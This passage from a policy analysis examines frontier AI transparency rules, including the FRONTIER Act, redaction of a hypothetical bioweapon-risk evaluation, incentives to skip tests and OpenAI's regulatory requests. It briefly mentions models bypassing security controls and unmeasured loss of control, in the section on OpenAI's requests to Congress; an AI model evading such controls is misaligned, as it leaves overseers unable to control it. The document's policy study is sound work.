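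Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Exceptions could work the same way, lapsing when the reason for secrecy no longer applies. A fixed end date would still be a useful backstop, because a developer may not announce that the reason has gone.

None of these controls helps if the developer is outside the law's scope. The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. This definition would cover some well-funded laboratories that California's law misses, but not those with almost no revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so regulation could only narrow the law's scope. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI,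 has no revenue test. It would cover any developer that has trained or begun training a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

### A dangerous biology result, step by step

Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 questions about growing a dangerous virus, under a rule with all six controls. The numbers are invented. Without safeguards, the model answers 31 correctly (62%). The average expert answers 18 correctly (36%), and the threshold is 20 (40%). With safeguards, the model answers two correctly (4%). One of the answers contains a way round a laboratory problem that usually stops beginners.

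1. Before the test, the developer registers it, giving the model version, the threshold and a plan to make eight attempts at each question.
2. After the test, the developer files everything with the regulator, including the questions and the model's answers.
3. It claims an exception for the questions, the answers and the name of the virus, because they could help an attacker. It also claims one for the number of attempts, as a trade secret. It gives written reasons for each claim.
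4. An auditor reads the full file on secure premises and compares it with the register. The auditor accepts the biological claims but objects to the claim about attempts, because many developers publish that number. The regulator rejects that claim.
5. On release day, the developer publishes the scores and what readers need to interpret them. It marks each place where it has withheld something.
6. The regulator adds the approved exceptions to its public log, with a review date two years later.
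7. At the review, the developer shows that the questions and answers are still dangerous, and the regulator renews the exception for them. By then other researchers have published work on the same risk, so the name of the virus no longer needs protection.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with and without safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert average, threshold and number of attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
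| Name of the virus | "A virus" for the first two years | Yes | Yes |
| Questions and answers | Only that they exist | Yes | Yes, on secure premises and without copying |
| Reasons for each exception | A general description | In full | In full |

The public would learn that the model is dangerous without its safeguards and that the safeguards worked on this test, but nothing about growing the virus.

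Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the developer might instead publish a sentence saying that it had assessed biological risk and applied appropriate safeguards. If that sentence was not misleading, the report would contain no redaction and the Under Secretary would receive no fuller copy. As a further check, the bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization, which could ask to see the whole test. The organization would judge whether the developer's risk controls are adequate and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

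If developers file the answers with a regulator, a thief who breaks into the archive could find every developer's most dangerous results. It might be safer for officials to inspect the few most sensitive passages at the company and file only a record of the inspection. The developer would have to keep the originals and prove later that it had not changed them.

### Whether publication discourages testing

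A developer that must publish bad results has a reason not to look for them. It can skip a test, choose an easier one or make less effort to draw out the model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to disclose could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. There is little direct evidence that this happens. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic, but it came mainly from what a bad result would have required the company to do, not from having to publish it.

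The objection applies when B is less than p × C, where B is what a test is worth to the developer, p is the chance of an alarming result and C is the cost of publishing one. A developer that cares only about its own costs would then skip the test. Suppose the test is worth $2 million, the chance of an alarming result is 10% and publishing one would cost $50 million in lost sales and lawsuits. The expected cost of publication is $5 million, which is more than the test is worth.

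The usual reply is that the law should also require the test. If the developer faces a fine F for skipping it and is caught with probability q, it will run the test when B + q × F is greater than p × C. A maximum fine of $1 million is too small in this example, because B + q × F would be only $3 million even if detection were certain. With a fine of $1 million a day for 30 days and a 20% chance of detection, the sum is $8 million and the developer runs the test.

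But the developer could still choose an easier test. If that test had only a 2% chance of an alarming result, the expected cost of publication would fall to $1 million. The developer could then meet the duty cheaply but would learn much less. The law would therefore also have to set a minimum standard for the test or let outsiders run it.

Drug regulation already combines a duty to test with a duty to publish. A company can't normally avoid publishing trial results by skipping the trials, because it needs the trials to get the drug approved.

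ARI comes closest to this approach for AI. Its blueprint would require developers to explain why their evaluation methods are sufficient, and their frameworks to meet minimum federal standards. Government examiners would test models themselves and inspect companies' practices, so they could find out if a developer had skipped an evaluation. The blueprint would also protect developers from penalties based solely on a truthful disclosure. That would make publishing bad results less risky, though customers could still leave and developers would have no immunity from lawsuits.

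The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could require the frameworks to include particular tests, which developers would then have to run because they must follow their frameworks. This would work best for risks that researchers know how to measure. Khan points out that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

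### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI's June blueprint asked Congress to require public frameworks and transparency reports, with "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan objects that these categories could cover almost anything, and that the proposed annual audit would not check them.

The blueprint has a stronger proposal on government tests. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Even so, the public would learn much more than it does from CAISI's evaluations now.

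In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. In the same article, Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, says the cost of complying could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. His objection is more persuasive for continuous monitoring than for publication, because a developer that has already run its tests can publish the results fairly cheaply.

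According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI asked Congress on 9 September for common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. It also wanted developers to give prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls. These rules would produce more evidence, but none of the listed requests would require developers to publish evaluation results.

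OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which Governor Newsom had signed by then. Whether California has amended SB 53 itself is unverified. Congress had not passed OpenAI's proposed national rules by early December.

### The federal bills in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its rules on transparency and incident reporting, along with a three-year limit on state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

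Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter against the three-year limit. They had reason to worry about publication, since the only American laws that require frontier developers to publish risk assessments are state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause on pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The clause could prevent New York's new AI office from using its power to require scores instead of summaries.

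Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants one national standard because differing state rules raise costs, especially for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is weaker for safety reports, because only a handful of rich developers have to publish evaluation results, and a report that meets the strictest state's rules will often meet the other states' rules too.

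The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical incident confidentially within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. California normally allows 15 days. Under the Act, the public would get only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2028.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that neither House proposal requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Third Way would require the most capable models to pass a review by CAISI or licensed private organizations, and would make the evaluations as transparent as practicable. A government reviewer could be slow or politically biased, as Sexton acknowledges, and a private one that depends on developers' fees might approve too much. CAISI's $15 million budget is also far below the $100 million a year that he considers necessary.

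The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan is already rewriting the bill. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

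Under the new version, somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. The answer won't always be clear. For example, a state might require developers to publish every score but let them redact freely, while the federal law might accept summaries but give a regulator the full text. A court might have to compare the two laws provision by provision.

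Democrats will control both chambers from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. In February the White House opposed a similar state bill, Utah's HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans. It called the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in 2027.
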